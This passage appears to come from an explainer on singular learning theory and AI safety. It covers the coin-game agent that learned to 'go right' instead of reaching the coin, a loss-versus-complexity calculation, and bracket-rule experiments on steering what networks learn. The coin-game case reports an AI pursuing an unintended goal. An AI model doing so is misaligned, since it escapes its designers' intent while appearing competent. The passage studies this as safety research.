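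His example is an agent that learned to play a video game in which it had to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, they found that the agent had learned to go right rather than to reach the coin. It still played competently, but it pursued a goal nobody had intended.

Under the free energy formula, the balance of loss and complexity could favour an unintended solution. Suppose a shortcut fails on one training example in 10,000, and each failure adds 5 to the loss on that example. Its average loss is then 0.0005 higher than the intended rule's. If its learning coefficient is lower by 50, the leading terms favour the shortcut until there are about 1.4 million training examples. If the shortcut never fails on the training data, more data of the same kind only strengthens the preference for it. Levine stresses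 that nothing in singular learning theory implies that the favoured solution will be the intended one.

Wang and Murfet's experiment with brackets comes closest to a demonstration. Networks could classify the training strings by checking either that the brackets nested correctly or that there were equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, because the data left out every string on which these two rules disagree. On the omitted strings, the answers of 100 networks matched the nesting rule only 31% of the time on average, and most networks had learned to count brackets instead.

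Wang and Murfet then added almost nested strings, which both rules reject. All 100 newly trained networks learned to count, and average accuracy on the omitted strings fell to 0.4%. Adding strings with almost equal numbers of opening and closing brackets raised it to about 50%. So training examples on which both rules agree can change what a network does on examples where they disagree.

The estimates of λ only partly matched the plan. The almost nested strings raised λ for the nesting rule and left it nearly unchanged for counting, as intended. The almost equal strings were supposed to raise λ for counting, but they mainly lowered it for nesting. This still raised λ for counting relative to nesting, and Wang and Murfet suggest that the changes to the data may have been too large for a method that assumes small ones.

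Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, hopes that the theory will help prevent accidents with AI, as scientific understanding did with steam engines. He wants to use it to interpret trained models and to guide what models learn. So far, the evidence that training can be steered toward either a simple unintended rule or the intended one comes from small networks and artificial tasks. These experiments don't show that a large language model has learned an unintended rule because that rule was less complex.

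Even very small cases remain unsolved. Levine reduces the coin game to one dimension and asks how likely a network is to learn "go right" instead of "go to the coin" when a small fraction of the training games place the coin away from the right-hand end. For linear models, the answer depends on how the input encodes the coin's position, not on the random starting weights. Nobody knows the answer for networks of finite width, even those with two hidden units.
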